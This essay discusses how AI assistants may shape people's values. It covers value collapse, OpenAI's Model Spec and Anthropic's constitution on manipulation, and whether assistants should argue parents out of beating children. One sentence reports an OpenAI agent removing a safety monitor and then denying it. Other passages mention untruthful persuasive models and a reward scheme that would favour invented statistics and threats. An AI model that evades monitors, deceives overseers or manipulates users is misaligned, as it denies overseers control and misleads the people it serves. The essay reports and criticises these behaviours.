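Ammann fears that AI could block legitimate changes in people's values as well as cause illegitimate ones. To explain how it could block them, she borrows the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. People who turn a value into a measure pay attention to what the measure captures and gradually stop noticing the rest. Students who pursue high grades, for example, may lose sight of curiosity. Ammann thinks that people improve their values by noticing what their current ones miss, so narrower attention makes mistakes harder to correct.

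AI could strengthen this effect. A manager who reads job applications may realise from an unusual candidate that the firm needs something nobody had put on the list. A system that applies the list is better at finding what the firm asked for, but it also more reliably ignores anything that isn't on it. Similarly, an assistant that knew Daniel had fallen asleep at a jazz concert would probably never have suggested another one.

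One reader of Ammann's essays objected that people don't want their deepest values to change, only their ideas about how to serve them. If so, an assistant that kept those values fixed would be helping its users. But the same reader admitted that people often can't tell which of their values are the deepest. A Swiss man in 1959 might have thought that keeping women out of politics was one of his deepest values, and later decided that what he really cared about was a decent family life.

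Suppose the Swiss had used an assistant that answered moral questions by reporting what most people thought. If a woman had asked whether she should have the vote, it would have told her, correctly, that most male voters were against it. Each answer would have been accurate, but together they would have helped the majority side, in conversations its opponents couldn't join. Presenting both sides is fairer, but someone has to decide which views to include. The reviewer who thought that votes for women would lead to votes for dogs would presumably have left out Mary Wollstonecraft's. A better assistant would also give the best arguments for unpopular views and mention how few people hold them.

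### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is facilitating human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes one of OpenAI's examples, in which a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. GPT breaks the rules if it places the order without asking or flatly refuses. It should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. If someone wants to learn a skill but asks GPT to do the work, it should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose, without lecturing them.

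*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reasoning behind such examples. GPT may point out that a user could later regret an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". Ammann had the same worry about relying on what an idealised version of a person would accept. But Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in hard cases.

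GPT should also approach questions objectively by default and shouldn't take a side merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. But users and developers can explicitly ask it to take one. If a campaign group built a voting guide on GPT and told it to favour the reform, the people using the guide might not know about the instruction. OpenAI forbids "targeted or scaled" manipulation in all uses of its models, but whether the guide broke that rule would depend on the definition of manipulation. OpenAI has committed to telling people the important rules behind a model's behaviour in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other developers to do the same but doesn't require it.

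*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) addresses the problem of scale more directly. It asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, partly because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. As a test for manipulation, it suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This test catches a hidden aim, but it could miss the referendum, where the assistant might have had nothing to hide in any single conversation.

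Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week before the update, the company had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations from a month before Anthropic published its constitution, so repeating their study is one way to test whether the new rules made a difference.

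### Talking people out of cruelty

Suppose two million parents who beat their children ask an assistant about discipline. It tells them truthfully what beating does to children, answers their objections and suggests other methods, and 5% of them stop. If its developer had forbidden it to argue about morals, those 100,000 parents would still be beating their children. That is a lot of harm to accept in order to keep an assistant from influencing people.

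A process standard gives an AI assistant little reason to avoid persuading parents to stop beating their children. The parents asked, heard true reasons, and could have disagreed or asked somebody else. Nobody would object if a doctor had persuaded them this way. The assistant reaches far more families than a doctor does, which would make a mistake more serious but also lets it help more children. If the advice turned out to be wrong, parents who had followed it would have lost very little. By contrast, an assistant that encouraged patients to seek an assisted death could do irreversible harm.

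OpenAI and Anthropic seem to differ on how far a model should pursue moral improvement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. Anthropic hopes that if Claude comes to see further than people do in ethics, it can use legitimate argument to help them see further too. OpenAI's caution makes sense for a model that might decide by itself which reforms a country needs. But the same caution would be a mistake when a parent asks whether beating a child is wrong, because an evasive answer also influences what the parent does next.

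The example depends heavily on the assistant being truthful, and the most persuasive models in the large British experiment often were not. A developer who rewarded an assistant for every parent who stopped beating their children would reward whatever worked, including invented statistics and threats. The developer would also choose the cause, train the assistant and measure its success, and users would have to trust it to choose the next cause equally well. It could instead reward accurate answers, tell parents that the assistant has a view, and let outsiders test what the assistant tells other people. Under that policy, some parents whom a lie would have stopped would continue beating their children.
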